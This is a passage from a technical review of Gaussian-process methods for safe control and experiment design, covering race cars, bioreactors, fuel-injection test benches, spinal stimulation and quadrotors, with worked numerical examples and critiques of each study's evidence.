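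The method tracks the covariance between the state and the learned correction to the physical model, because ignoring it gives the wrong variance for the predicted state. Suppose the physical model has a slope of 1 and the correction, which describes friction, has a slope of −0.3. An error in the state then shrinks to 0.7 of its size, and its variance to 0.49 of its previous value. A controller that treated the two parts as independent would add 1 and 0.09 and predict that the variance grows by a factor of 1.09. If the correction's slope were +0.3, the true factor would be 1.69, but the controller would still predict 1.09 and so underestimate the uncertainty.

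### Planning with feedback

Over a long plan, the spread can grow until the margins leave no permitted position. In the earlier example with a slope of 1.2, the standard deviation reached 0.92 after ten steps, which requires a margin of 1.51 at 95 per cent. But that calculation assumes the controller carries out ten planned actions without looking. In reality it will see an error and correct it. The prediction can include this if the planner chooses a rule for each step:

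action = planned action + K × (predicted mean state − actual state)

The gain K sets how strongly the controller reacts. If the reaction reduces the slope from 1.2 to 0.6, the standard deviation never exceeds 0.125 and the margin is 0.21. Corrections use some of the available action, so the limits on actions need margins too. If one unit of action moves the state by one unit, K is 0.6 here and the planner must keep about 0.12 units of action in reserve.

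Hewing and colleagues tested planning with feedback on a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle's linear model is unstable, so an uncorrected error in the worst direction grows by 10 per cent per step, or about 28-fold over the 35-step horizon. The controller began with no measurements of the water's nonlinear friction, added one every half-second and kept the latest 30. It had to keep the pitch angle from falling more than 10 degrees below a changing target, with a margin of two standard deviations. In the first manoeuvre it had no data for the speeds it would need, so its plan stayed well clear of the limit towards the end of the horizon. An ordinary MPC controller, which used the linear model and no margins, broke the limit twice.

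### Thinning the GP

The work needed to calculate a GP's variance grows with the square of the number of data points. A race car's controller has to predict 30 future states, many times over, within 20 milliseconds. Hewing and colleagues therefore summarise the data with ten representative inputs, called inducing points. They place these points along the previous plan because the next plan will probably be close to it. The approximation is good near these points and poorer elsewhere.

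*Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars* (Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger, 2017), an earlier simulation study, compared a full GP trained on 350 points with the thinned version. The full GP took 105 milliseconds per plan on average, more than the 30 available. The thinned version took 12 milliseconds, plus 2.5 to move the inducing points after each plan.

Another shortcut, which affects the car's behaviour more, is that the controller calculates the variances along its previous plan and holds the resulting margins fixed while it optimises the new one. It therefore can't take into account that the model may be more certain along a different line through the corner, which would allow a narrower margin. If the new plan departs sharply from the old one, the margins will have been calculated for the wrong states. This error is usually small because the plans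 are only 20 milliseconds apart, but it is largest when the car suddenly has to change course.

### Results on the track

The hardware experiment began with 20 laps using the physical model alone. With this poorly tuned model, the car drove erratically and had several small collisions with the track boundaries. Hewing and colleagues then trained the GPs on 325 data points from these laps and ran 20 more laps.

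| | Physical model only | With GP and margins |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step prediction error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Plans ready within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The average lap was almost 7 per cent faster, and nearly all the persistent faults in the driving line disappeared. The physical-model controller reached higher top speeds but often had trouble when braking for slow corners.

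The margins in this experiment were only one standard deviation wide, for which the circular formula guarantees a 39 per cent probability of staying on the track at each step. The true probability is higher, because only errors towards the nearer edge can take the car off the track. It is roughly 84 per cent when the predicted position is exactly at the tightened limit, provided the variance is right. Hewing and colleagues also applied the margins to only the first 20 of 30 steps, to avoid excessive caution, and planned without feedback. The experiment shows that a GP-based controller can run on a real car at this speed, but it did not test a 95 per cent safety requirement.

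It also cannot separate the benefit of better predictions from that of the margins. Hewing and colleagues credit both, but they did not run a controller that used the GP's mean without margins. The physical-model controller missed its deadline for almost a quarter of its plans, which may have cost it time as well. The simulation study is more informative because one of its controllers knew the true model and apparently used no margins. These are averages over 200 noisy laps:

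| Controller | Lap time | Track violation (mean square, × 10⁻³) | One-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model only | 9.55 s | 65.11 | 1.20 |
| True model | 8.76 s | 2.88 | 0.33 |
| Full GP with margins | 8.80 s | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Thinned GP with margins | 8.90 s | 1.20 | 0.28 |

The first row leaves out eight runs in which the car lost the track completely. The true-model controller saved 0.79 seconds per lap and the full GP saved 0.75, so better predictions can explain the whole gain in speed. The margins probably explain much of the remaining difference in safety, because the thinned GP predicted only slightly better than the true-model controller, yet its violations were less than half as large. The comparison is imperfect because the GPs also learned to correct an error from dividing time into steps, and the true-model controller did not.

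On the real car, Hewing and colleagues ignored the learned correction to sideways speed, which is hard to estimate reliably. *Learning-based model predictive control with moving horizon state estimation for autonomous racing* (2025) combines a GP-corrected model with an estimator that works out the car's state from recent measurements. That controller performed well on two tracks but has not yet been validated experimentally.

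### Errors that repeat at every step

The main objection to cautious MPC is that its stated probabilities may be wrong even when the GP is right. The variance recursion treats the model's errors at successive steps as independent, but tyres that grip less than predicted will probably do so all the way round a corner. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019) raised this objection to the standard way of propagating uncertainty, which the racing controller also uses, in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*.

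In one of their examples, the state at each step is 95 per cent of its previous value plus random noise and an unknown offset. Suppose the noise and the offset each have a standard deviation of 1. If the offset changes at every step, the standard deviation of the state after 30 steps is 4.4. If the offset is constant, it is 16.0. A safety margin calculated to hold with 95 per cent probability in the first case would hold with only 68 per cent probability in the second.

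The two cases look identical one step ahead, so checking one-step predictions cannot distinguish them. The racing papers' evidence for an accurate variance came from such a check, which compared measured yaw-rate errors with the GP's one-step error band. Uncertainty over several steps is understated most in models with long length scales, because neighbouring predictions then share most of their error. These models also learn the most from few data. Replanning every 20 milliseconds limits the effect of the error, but the car may already be going too fast for the corner when the error becomes apparent.

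Hewing and colleagues proposed keeping the correlations between steps in the recursion, which makes the computation grow with the square of the horizon. Their correction was almost exact for a constant offset but had significant errors when the unknown quantity multiplied the state. In *The Past Does Matter*, Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022) likewise concluded that earlier work had wrongly assumed independence between steps, and they extended the analysis to continuous-time models. A more direct approach is to plan against many sampled models, each consistent from one step to the next.

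The developers of cautious MPC do not claim to have proved it safe. Hewing's doctoral thesis, *Predictive Control of Uncertain Systems* (2020), describes the method's uncertainty estimate as approximate and gives formal guarantees only for linear systems.

### Margins from simulated runs

Bradford, Imsland and colleagues avoid the independence assumption in *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* (2019) by calculating the margins, which they call back-offs, before operation begins. They had introduced the method in a shorter paper, *Nonlinear model predictive control with explicit back-offs for Gaussian process state space* (2019), and tested it on a batch reactor.

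A GP describes many possible plants, and a program can sample one of them step by step. It samples the next state from the GP's prediction, adds that state to the training data as if it were an exact measurement, and samples the following state from the updated GP. This keeps the model errors consistent within a run, so if the run returned to an earlier input, the sampled function would have the same value there.

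Bradford and colleagues sample 1,000 plants and let the controller operate each one. The controller reacts to what happens in each run, so the spread of results includes the effect of feedback. They first estimate the back-off for each limit and time step as the gap between a nominal run, which follows the mean prediction, and a level that 90 per cent of the sampled runs stay within. The program then multiplies all the back-offs by a common factor and repeats the simulations, adjusting the factor until enough runs satisfy every limit from start to finish. About 922 of the 1,000 runs must succeed to give 99 per cent confidence that the success rate is at least 90 per cent.

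This requirement covers a whole run, whereas cautious MPC sets a probability for each predicted state. Even a 95 per cent requirement for each state would allow the race car to be off the track for an average of 24 of the 480 steps in a lap. The back-off method also does more of its computing in advance. Its controller plans with the GP's mean and fixed limits, so the caution adds almost no computation during operation. Preparation can involve 16 rounds of 1,000 runs with 12 decisions each, which makes 192,000 optimisations and takes about three hours at 54 milliseconds per optimisation.

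The back-offs depend on the time since the start, not on the plant's actual state. This suits a batch process, which starts under similar conditions each time and runs for a known period, but a race car that meets unexpected ice needs a margin that responds to the new conditions.

The case study is a simulated ten-day batch in which cyanobacteria produce phycocyanin, a natural blue pigment. Every 20 hours the controller sets the light intensity and the inflow of nitrate. Nitrate must stay below 800 mg/L throughout and end below 150 mg/L, and the ratio of pigment to biomass is also limited. Bradford and colleagues allowed a 10 per cent probability of breaking any of these limits during the batch.

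| Training data | Controller | Average nitrate back-off (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 evenly spread points | Fixed model | 205.8 |
| 60 evenly spread points | Fixed model | 34.2 |
| 100 evenly spread points | Fixed model | 38.8 |
| 50 evenly spread points | Model updated during the batch | 54.0 |
| 50 points from earlier batches | Fixed model | 36.2 |
| 50 points from earlier batches | Fixed model, variance penalty | 23.3 |

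Some controllers exceeded the nitrate limit by as much as 50 mg/L when the back-offs were set to zero, but the controllers stayed within the limits when back-offs were used. Updating the model during the batch cut the average nitrate back-off to about a quarter of its value without updating, because the simulated runs included these updates. With larger data sets, updating made almost no difference.

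The controller in the last row adds a penalty on the variance one step ahead, much like the penalty in the pH study. The penalty reduced the back-offs by about a third and lowered performance only slightly. This controller also respected the nitrate limit without any back-offs, probably because it followed a route that earlier batches had shown to be feasible. Staying near the data can therefore partly replace a safety margin, provided the data come from safe operation.

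The probability calculated from the sampled plants is valid only if the GP describes the uncertainty correctly. With 50 evenly spread points (first row of the table), every sampled plant met the limits even without back-offs, so the search for a suitable factor failed. But Bradford and colleagues list this controller among those that broke the nitrate limit on the simulated real plant when the back-offs were zero. The 1,000 sampled plants apparently did not resemble the simulated real plant closely enough, and drawing more samples from the same GP would not have corrected that.

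## Engine and injection test benches: choosing informative experiments within safe limits

In the pH, racing and bioprocess studies, uncertainty mostly hinders control. Test benches are used to collect data, so engineers there seek out settings where the GP's variance is high, because measurements at those settings are most informative. But the model is also least able to predict there whether the engine will overheat or a fuel line will burst. A variance ceiling would avoid this danger only by ruling out the most useful measurements.

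### A separate model of safety

Active learning means choosing each measurement for what it will teach the model. Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, adapted it to machines such as combustion engines and gas turbines by using two GPs. One learns the quantity of interest, such as fuel consumption. The other is a classifier that separates safe inputs from unsafe ones. In outline, the next measurement is the solution of

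maximise s_f(x)

subject to Pr(x is safe) > 1 − α

where s_f is the first model's predictive standard deviation and α is the risk that the engineer accepts. Schreiter and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a normal distribution is ½ log(2πe s²) and so ranks inputs in the same order as the standard deviation.

An experiment is more informative where fuel consumption is uncertain, but uncertainty about safety can rule it out. Suppose the exhaust must stay below 850 °C and α is 5 per cent. At one setting, the standard deviation for consumption is 5 units and the predicted exhaust temperature is 700 °C, with a standard deviation of 20. At another, the standard deviation for consumption is 8 units, but the predicted temperature is 780 °C with a standard deviation of 60, so the probability of staying below the limit is only 88 per cent, less than the required 95. The method therefore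 chooses the first setting. If later data make the temperature prediction more certain, the second may be allowed.

Schreiter and colleagues derived an upper bound on the probability of failure and tested their method on an inverted pendulum, using it to explore control policies for holding the pendulum upright.

Yes-or-no labels give little warning of danger, because a setting just inside the limit gets the same label as one far inside it. Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, use a continuous safety indicator z, which is zero or more when the machine is safe. For a fluid system with pressure ψ they choose

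z = 1 − exp((ψ − ψ_max) / λ)

For example, with a limit of 18 MPa and λ = 2 MPa, z is 0.98 at 10 MPa, 0.63 at 16 MPa, 0 at 18 MPa and −1.72 at 20 MPa. The second GP learns z from such values, so it can detect that the limit is near without an experiment having to cross it. This requires a sensor that measures the hazard while the experiment runs.

### How far one safe measurement reaches

The method of Zimmer and colleagues starts with a few experiments in a small region known to be safe and works outwards. To illustrate the step size, suppose a single noise-free measurement gives z = 1, and the safety model has a squared-exponential kernel with prior variance 1 and length scale 1. The table gives the greatest distance from that measurement at which the method would permit another.

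| Accepted risk α | Prior mean of z is 0 | Prior mean of z is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | no limit | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 0.02% | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The prior mean matters because a GP's predictions return to it far from the data. With the usual prior mean of zero, the predicted z stays slightly positive at any distance, so every setting is allowed if the accepted risk is 50 per cent. Zimmer and colleagues set the safety model's prior mean to −2 and its standard deviation to 1, so that unexplored settings count as unsafe, with a 2.3 per cent probability of being safe. At a strict risk limit, the prior mean makes little difference because the growing standard deviation stops the search first.

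The finite distances in the table are proportional to the length scale, so overestimating it makes every step too long.

### Planning a trajectory instead of a point

The output of many machines depends on past inputs as well as current ones. In a fuel-injection system, for example, the pressure depends on the current engine speed and actuation signal and on their values over the last few moments. An engineer cannot place such a system directly in an interesting state. The experiment has to steer it there through other states, which also yield data and may be dangerous.

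Buisson-Fenet, Solowjow and Trimpe (2020), in *Actively Learning Gaussian Process Dynamics*, measured how much planning the route improves the model, without any safety limit. On a simulated pendulum, choosing each action for its immediate information gave a final prediction error of 9.9. Picking an informative state first and then steering to it gave 5.8, about the same as a standard random test signal. Optimising the information collected over the next 15 steps, and replanning at every step, reduced the error to 1.4 and covered 46 per cent of the region of interest, compared with 22 per cent for the random signal. On a two-link robot arm, however, the random signal did as well as replanning.

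Zimmer and colleagues plan in short sections. The input to both GPs is the current setting together with several past ones:

x_k = (u_k, u_{k−1}, …)

Each section is a ramp that begins where the last one ended, so the only thing to choose is its end point. The models predict the output and the safety indicator at m points along the ramp, with m = 5 in the tests. The next ramp solves

maximise det Σ_f

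subject to Pr(z₁ ≥ 0, …, z_m ≥ 0) > 1 − α

where Σ_f is the covariance matrix of the m predicted outputs. Its diagonal holds their variances and the other entries show how strongly their errors are related.

The determinant is smaller when two measurements would give much of the same information. Suppose two points on one ramp each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The determinant is then 0.19. If two points on another ramp each have a variance of 0.7 and their correlation is 0.1, the determinant is 0.485. Maximising the determinant therefore selects the other ramp, even though the first has the higher total variance, because a second measurement on the first ramp would add little.

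The safety condition applies to the ramp as a whole. If each of five points has a 95 per cent probability of being safe, the probability that all five are safe is 77 per cent if their errors are independent and 95 per cent if their errors are identical. Neighbouring points on a ramp usually have similar errors, so multiplying the separate probabilities would reject many ramps that meet the limit. Zimmer and colleagues therefore estimate the joint probability by drawing random samples from the safety GP.

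The model takes the engineer's settings as inputs, not its own earlier predictions, so uncertainty does not build up along the ramp as it does in the race car's predictions. Zimmer and colleagues suggest an extension to models that also use past outputs, with the predicted mean in place of outputs not yet measured. Girard and colleagues found that this naive method gives unrealistically small error bars, so an engineer who adopted it would need another way to carry the uncertainty forward.

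### What the failure bound requires

Zimmer and colleagues divide the permitted risk equally among the ramps, just as one can divide it among several limits in cautious MPC. If each of N ramps has a risk of at most α, the total risk is at most Nα, so a total of 5 per cent over 250 ramps allows 0.02 per cent per ramp.

The proof assumes that the initial safe data are sufficient for the safety GP to quantify its uncertainty correctly. This must hold for intervals of every width, and a risk of 0.02 per cent depends on the far tail of the distribution, about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the predicted one and every ramp goes up to the limit. If we treat each ramp as a single prediction, its risk rises from 0.02 to about 0.9 per cent. If failures are independent, the probability of at least one in 250 ramps rises from about 5 to about 90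 per cent. An error of that size is plausible, since the error bars in the pH study seem to have been two to three times too narrow.

Such small risks are also hard to compute. At 0.02 per cent, only about one random sample in 5,000 is unsafe, so a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of samples for every ramp that the optimiser considers. Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, reduce this number by using samples only to estimate the median of the worst value along a trajectory. A few hundred samples are enough for that, and the theory of Gaussian processes then bounds the probability that the worst value exceeds its median by a given amount. For example, if the median of the highest pressure is 15 MPa and the largest standard deviation along the trajectory is 0.8 MPa, an 18 MPa limit is 3.75 standard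 deviations away, and the probability of exceeding it is at most about 0.01 per cent. Tebbe and colleagues validated the method on a real engine example.

Zimmer and colleagues also prove that the average determinant shrinks as the number of ramps n grows, at a rate of log(n)^(d+1)/n, where d is the number of inputs to the GP. This rate describes only the long run, because with the seven inputs of their injection system, the expression rises until n is about 3,000. A small determinant also does not ensure small variances. For example, if two points each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the determinant of their covariance matrix is only 0.02.

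The theorem also doesn't show that the search will find the whole safe region. The determinant criterion favors measurements that are informative about the output, and the safety model improves only as a by-product. If the output is already well known near the edge of the permitted region, the method is unlikely to measure there, even if doing so would show that much more of the space is safe. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) instead choose measurements that are informative about safety.

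### Tests on a high-pressure injection system

Zimmer and colleagues ran their main test on a high-pressure injection system, which delivers fuel to an engine. They varied the engine speed and the actuation signal, and some combinations would have raised the pressure above the safe limit of 18 MPa. The models started with 25 trajectories around a safe point chosen by an expert, and the method then planned 250 ramps. The safety indicator was computed from the pressure, which was also the quantity of interest, so every measurement informed both the pressure model and the safety model.

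The baseline drew ramps at random and used the first that met the same safety condition. Zimmer and colleagues report that their method reduced the model error faster than the baseline and identified the safe region sooner. They show the errors and the percentage of unsafe trajectories as box plots over five repetitions, without giving the numbers. Because both methods used the same safety condition, the comparison measures the benefit of choosing informative ramps, not that of the safety model.

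In a simulated test with the safety condition switched off, more than 40 per cent of the experiments broke the limit on average, both for the proposed method and for an older one based on how sensitive the predictions are to the ramp's end point. The test on the injection system still provides little evidence about the failure bound, because the main comparison accepted a risk of at least 50 per cent per ramp. Over 250 ramps, the bound Nα is then at least 125, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing.

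The pessimistic prior mean also protected the equipment by keeping the search close to earlier safe measurements, as in the first row of the table. In addition, the system interrupted any ramp that exceeded the pressure limit. Zimmer and colleagues counted these interrupted ramps as unsafe, so an unsafe experiment on this bench usually meant a lost measurement rather than a burst pipe. They present the accepted risk as a way to trade speed against safety, which is reasonable when a cut-off exists. Without one, the engineer would need a value of α closer to 0.02 per cent and would have to take much smaller steps.

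### Experiments aimed at a later task

An engineer may not need a model that is accurate everywhere. *Experiment Design with Gaussian Process Regression with Applications to Chance-Constrained Control* (Anderson, Byl and Hespanha, 2025) presents a method that chooses the experiment with the best expected effect on a later controller. The paper introduces the method with the example of a racing driver who has one test lap left and should use it for whatever will most improve the race lap.

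The method simulates many possible outcomes of a proposed experiment. For each outcome, it adds the simulated data to the GP, finds the best controller for the updated model and records that controller's expected cost. It then adjusts the experiment to lower the average of these costs. This takes a lot of computing, because designing one experiment with 1,000 adjustments and 80 outcomes for each requires solving 80,000 control problems.

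Anderson and colleagues tested designed experiments on a simulated one-dimensional vehicle that had to stop between positions 1 and 1.05 as quickly as possible. Going past 1.05 counted as a crash. The controller did not know in advance that the vehicle moved about four times as far for the same input between positions 0.75 and 1.4. The designed experiment mainly reduced the model's uncertainty about very small inputs near the finish, where the controller would need them. Afterwards, a larger share of controllers could keep the predicted crash risk below 25 per cent than after a random experiment or a trial run of the current best plan. The exception was a data set of ten earlier trials, for which running the current best feedback controller worked better.

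The 25 per cent limit applies only to the final controller. During data collection, the method limits the size of the inputs but not where the vehicle goes, so the vehicle could crash during the test lap. Anderson and colleagues call adding such constraints "critical for real-world applications".

Floch, Péni and Tóth (2025), in *Gaussian-Process-based Adaptive Tracking Control with Dynamic Active Learning for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, aim for general model accuracy and run their experiments on a real one-tenth-scale car. Two GPs correct a physical model, as in the racing study. To plan an informative drive, a program starts from a figure-of-eight path and shifts seven points on it sideways by up to 25 cm, while varying the speed between 0.5 and 2 m/s. It simulates each candidate drive and adds up the predicted variance along it. It also adds each simulated state to the training inputs,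 so that returning to the same state adds less to the total. The program can calculate the variance before the car drives the route because a GP's variance does not depend on the measured outputs.

In simulation, the total variance on a separate test route fell after each of five such drives. The real car was tested pulling a 2.5 kg trailer over foam. Its typical sideways error was 1 cm when the controller used GPs trained on ordinary drives and one planned drive, and 8 cm without the GPs. Floch and colleagues did not test GPs trained only on the ordinary drives, so the benefit of active learning on the car is unknown.

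Safety during data collection depends on fixed limits on the car's path and speed, and no model learns what is dangerous. The program plans the drive with the physical model, and the experiment is needed because that model has errors. The car may therefore deviate most from the planned path where the drive is most informative. Fixed limits are enough for a small car in an empty laboratory, but on a road they would have to allow for this deviation.

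### Limiting how far reality can depart from the plan

Reichel and Hirche (2026), in *Active Learning of Flows from Curve Observations using Gaussian Processes*, limit this deviation directly. They bound the distance d between the planned and the true trajectory by

rate of change of d = L d + β s

where s is the GP's predictive standard deviation at the planned state (combined over all dimensions), β is the multiplier of a confidence band and L limits how quickly nearby trajectories separate. The plan ends when d reaches a chosen maximum M. The planner can therefore look far ead in familiar regions but only a short way ahead in unfamiliar ones.

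With their settings of L = 2, β = 0.5 and M = 2, a plan can last 0.29 time units if the standard deviation is a constant 10, and 2.2 time units if it is a constant 0.1. Reducing the standard deviation a hundredfold therefore extends the plan only by a factor of about 7.6, because even a small error grows exponentially.

Reichel and Hirche also change the objective. They minimise the variance that will remain over the whole region afterwards, instead of seeking high variance along the path. They tested this on a simulated mass on a spring. The table shows how much the median prediction error fell, over 15 kernel settings, for versions that replan at every step.

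| Starting data | High variance along the path | Whole region, fixed horizon | Whole region, limited deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.66 | 12.71 | 9.41 |
| 100 points around the centre | 0.03 | 0.04 | 4.76 |
| 120 points in a surrounding ring | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.99 |

The older approach did well without starting data. Inside a well-measured area, it usually got stuck instead of exploring beyond it, because the variance there was close to zero in every direction and the optimiser had no slope to follow. Limiting the deviation helped by letting the planner plan far enough ahead to include states outside that area.

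The tests contained no hazards, and the limit M on deviation is not itself a safety limit. But if a plan stayed more than M away from every known hazard, the true trajectory would avoid them all with the probability given by the confidence band.

### A person reviews the proposed experiments

Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development*, leave the final choice of experiment to a person. They simulate a two-week culture of hamster cells with eight adjustable inputs, including temperature, acidity and feeds. They want the recipe that gives the highest product concentration while keeping purity above 80 per cent. They are looking for the best recipe rather than the best model, but the choice between safe and informative experiments is similar.

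GPs predict the concentration and purity each recipe will give. A program then lists the recipes that no other recipe beats on every criterion. The criteria are the predicted concentration, its uncertainty, the probability of meeting the purity requirement, and a cautious estimate of the concentration if someone makes small errors in carrying out the recipe. The reviewer sets a minimum for each criterion and picks from the recipes that meet them all.

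In the worked example, few early recipes were likely to be pure enough, so the reviewer set the minimum probability of meeting the purity requirement at 60 per cent. From the remaining recipes, the reviewer chose the five most uncertain. After six rounds the models had improved, and the reviewer raised the minimum to 90 per cent. Only three recipes then met all the requirements, so the next batch had three experiments instead of five.

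The purity requirement therefore constrains data collection only loosely. At a probability of exactly 60 per cent, two in five experiments would fail it on average. The ten initial experiments had no purity requirement, and the reviewer may relax the minimum if no recipes remain. Stricker and colleagues distinguish this kind of constrained search, in which only the final recipe must meet the limit, from safe search, in which every experiment must meet it with high probability. The looser kind suits a purity target because an impure batch wastes two weeks and some materials but injures nobody.

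It is still unclear how much a reviewer's judgement helps. Stricker and colleagues compared four automatic selection rules in place of human reviewers. The rule that always picked the best recipe on the list did best, but it relied on the simulator's true values, which no real expert would have. Always choosing the most uncertain recipe did poorly, as did choosing the worst. Stricker and colleagues acknowledge that a real reviewer may be biased or set the wrong requirements. For a hazard such as excess pressure, a reviewer who relaxed the minimum to keep the experiments going would also remove the protection.

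## Spinal stimulation and quadrotors: optimising without testing unsafe settings

In the cell-culture study, the reviewer wanted the best recipe and could accept some failed batches. A doctor looking for the best electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury has less freedom, because a bad setting may hurt the patient. Safe Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting by experiment while trying never to test an unsafe one. Its best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015).

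A setting is whatever stays fixed during one trial, such as the electrode positions or the gains of a flight controller. Each trial gives one noisy score, and a GP predicts the score from the setting. A setting is safe if its true score is at or above a threshold h.

### One round of SafeOpt

The search needs at least one setting that is known to be safe before it starts. Each round then has five steps:

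1. Compute the confidence band of every setting x, from a lower bound l(x) to an upper bound u(x). SafeOpt keeps only the overlap with earlier bands, so a band never widens.
2. Extend the safe set. A new setting x′ joins if some setting x in the set satisfies l(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them and L is the Lipschitz constant.
3. Within the safe set, mark the settings that might be the best. These are the ones whose upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound in the set.
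4. Also mark the settings that might enlarge the safe set. These are the ones that would certify at least one new setting if their true score equalled their upper bound.
5. Test the marked setting with the widest band and update the GP.

Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 1, and the lower bound at a tested setting is 0.3. The score can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, so every setting within a distance of 0.3 scores at least 0 and is added to the safe set. With L = 2, the distance would be 0.15.

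Repeating a test can also enlarge the set by raising the lower bound. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, β is 2 and the prior is too broad to matter, a single score of 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0.3. Four scores averaging 0.5 give a lower bound of 0.4, because averaging four measurements halves the noise.

The table shows a later round with the same threshold and L = 1. The settings lie on a line starting at 0, and the safe set runs from 0 to 1.9.

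| Setting | Confidence band | Might be the best? | Might certify settings up to | Width of band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 0.7 | No | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 to 1.0 | Yes | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.3 | Yes | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1.9 | 0.0 to 0.8 | No | 2.7 | 0.8 |

SafeOpt skips setting 0 because it cannot be the best setting and testing it cannot enlarge the safe set. Of the other three settings, it tests 1.9 because that one has the widest band, even though it cannot be the best. If the test raises the lower bound there to 0.5, the safe set extends to 2.4.

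A simpler rule would always test the safe setting with the highest upper bound, which is 1.0 in the table. Sui and colleagues compared the two rules on 100 random functions, each from 100 starting points. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable score. The simpler rule sometimes neglected low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a local optimum. Both rules very rarely tested an unsafe setting, but the functions came from the same GP prior that the program used, so its assumptions were exactly right.

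### A limit on settings, not on states

The MPC controllers in the pH and racing studies check the states they expect to pass through. SafeOpt has no model of how the system moves and checks only a setting's predicted score over a whole trial. Uncertainty therefore doesn't build up over a horizon, but SafeOpt cannot react to anything that happens during the trial. Its certification also applies only to the kind of trial it was made for, so a flight controller that is safe for a one-metre move may be unsafe in a tight turn.

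The safe set still stays close to the data, although no rule limits the variance. Farther from the tests, the variance rises and the lower bound drops, so only settings near a test can be used to certify their neighbours. How far away those neighbours can be also depends on the score. With L = 1, a lower bound of 3 certifies settings up to ten times as far away as a lower bound of 0.3 does.

### The best setting within reach

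SafeOpt's theorem guarantees, with at least a chosen probability, both that every tested setting meets the limit and that, after enough tests, the setting with the highest lower bound has a true score within ε of the best reachable one. The theorem assumes that the starting settings are safe, L is correct, the noise is bounded, and the engineer knows an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, which is hard to establish in practice.

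A setting is reachable if a chain of certificates leads to it from the starting set. Suppose the settings from 0 to 3 are safe, with a best score of 1.2, and those from 5 to 8 are safe, with a best score of 3, but the settings in between are unsafe. A search that starts at 1 will end with a score of 1.2, because no chain of certificates crosses the gap.

Safe settings can block the search if their scores are too low. If L is 1 and neighbouring settings are 0.1 apart, a setting must score at least 0.1 to certify the next one, even with perfect measurements. A long stretch of safe settings that score 0.05 therefore stops the search. Overestimating L makes this worse, while underestimating it can lead the search to certify unsafe settings.

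The number of tests that the theorem requires is very large. In this report's notation, where β multiplies the standard deviation, the number of tests t must satisfy

t ≥ β² γ C (N + 1) / ε²

Here N is the number of reachable settings, γ is the most information that t tests can give about the function, and C = 8 / log(1 + 1/σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 1,000 reachable settings, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the part after β²γ is already more than 170,000. Real searches stop after a few dozen tests, so although the theorem shows that the search will eventually succeed, it gives little indication of how good the result will be at that point.

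### Spinal stimulation in rats

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. An implanted electrode array stimulates the spinal cord, and the therapist wants the configuration that produces the most activity in the lower-limb muscles. Four numbers give the positions of the positive and negative electrodes in each configuration. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 configurations. Bad configurations hinder rehabilitation and are often painful, so the muscle response had to stay above a threshold.

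The experiment compared SafeOpt with the simpler safe rule and with GP-UCB, a standard optimiser that tests the setting with the highest upper bound, whether or not it is safe. GP-UCB broke the limit fairly quickly. The two safe methods explored a large part of the reachable set, and the settings they tested had clearly better responses on average than those GP-UCB tested. The two safe methods did about equally well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for restricting the search to a safe set than for SafeOpt's way of choosing tests.

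No animal received a stimulation that SafeOpt had chosen. Sui and colleagues also fitted the kernel to the recorded stimulations, whereas a therapist treating a new patient would have to choose a kernel with few or no measurements from that patient. The safety limit is also rough, because it uses muscle activity as a proxy for pain. A painful configuration that produced a strong response would count as both safe and good.

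### Tuning a quadrotor in flight

The first test on a real robot followed soon after. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used SafeOpt to tune two controller gains on a small commercial drone with four rotors. The gains determine how strongly the controller reacts to position errors and to speed. In each trial the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the program scored the next five seconds, taking off points for position error, speed, tilt and control effort.

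They dropped the Lipschitz constant, so there was one fewer number to choose. A setting counts as safe if its own lower bound is above the threshold. To find out whether a test might enlarge the safe set, the program updates the GP as if the test had returned the upper bound, then counts the newly certified settings. Sui and colleagues had already suggested using the confidence band in this way. The safety part of the theorem still holds, but it is harder to prove that the search will explore everything within reach.

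Under this rule, the kernel determines the size of the steps. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Matérn-3/2 kernel with a length scale of 0.05 for both gains, and a β of 2. After one noise-free score one prior standard deviation above the threshold, settings up to 0.016 away count as safe, which is about two steps on their grid of 10,000 settings. If the score is three prior standard deviations above the threshold, the distance increases to 0.044. Far from all tests, the lower bound is two prior standard deviations below the threshold, so no setting there can count as safe.

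The search began with a stable but sluggish controller and ran for 30 trials, and none of the tested settings fell below the safety threshold. The program kept its first few tests close together while it established a small safe region, then spread them widely to enlarge the region, and finally concentrated on the best part of it. Berkenkamp and colleagues show the improvement as flight paths, without giving a percentage. The final controller moved the drone to its target quickly and smoothly, after the initial one had responded poorly.

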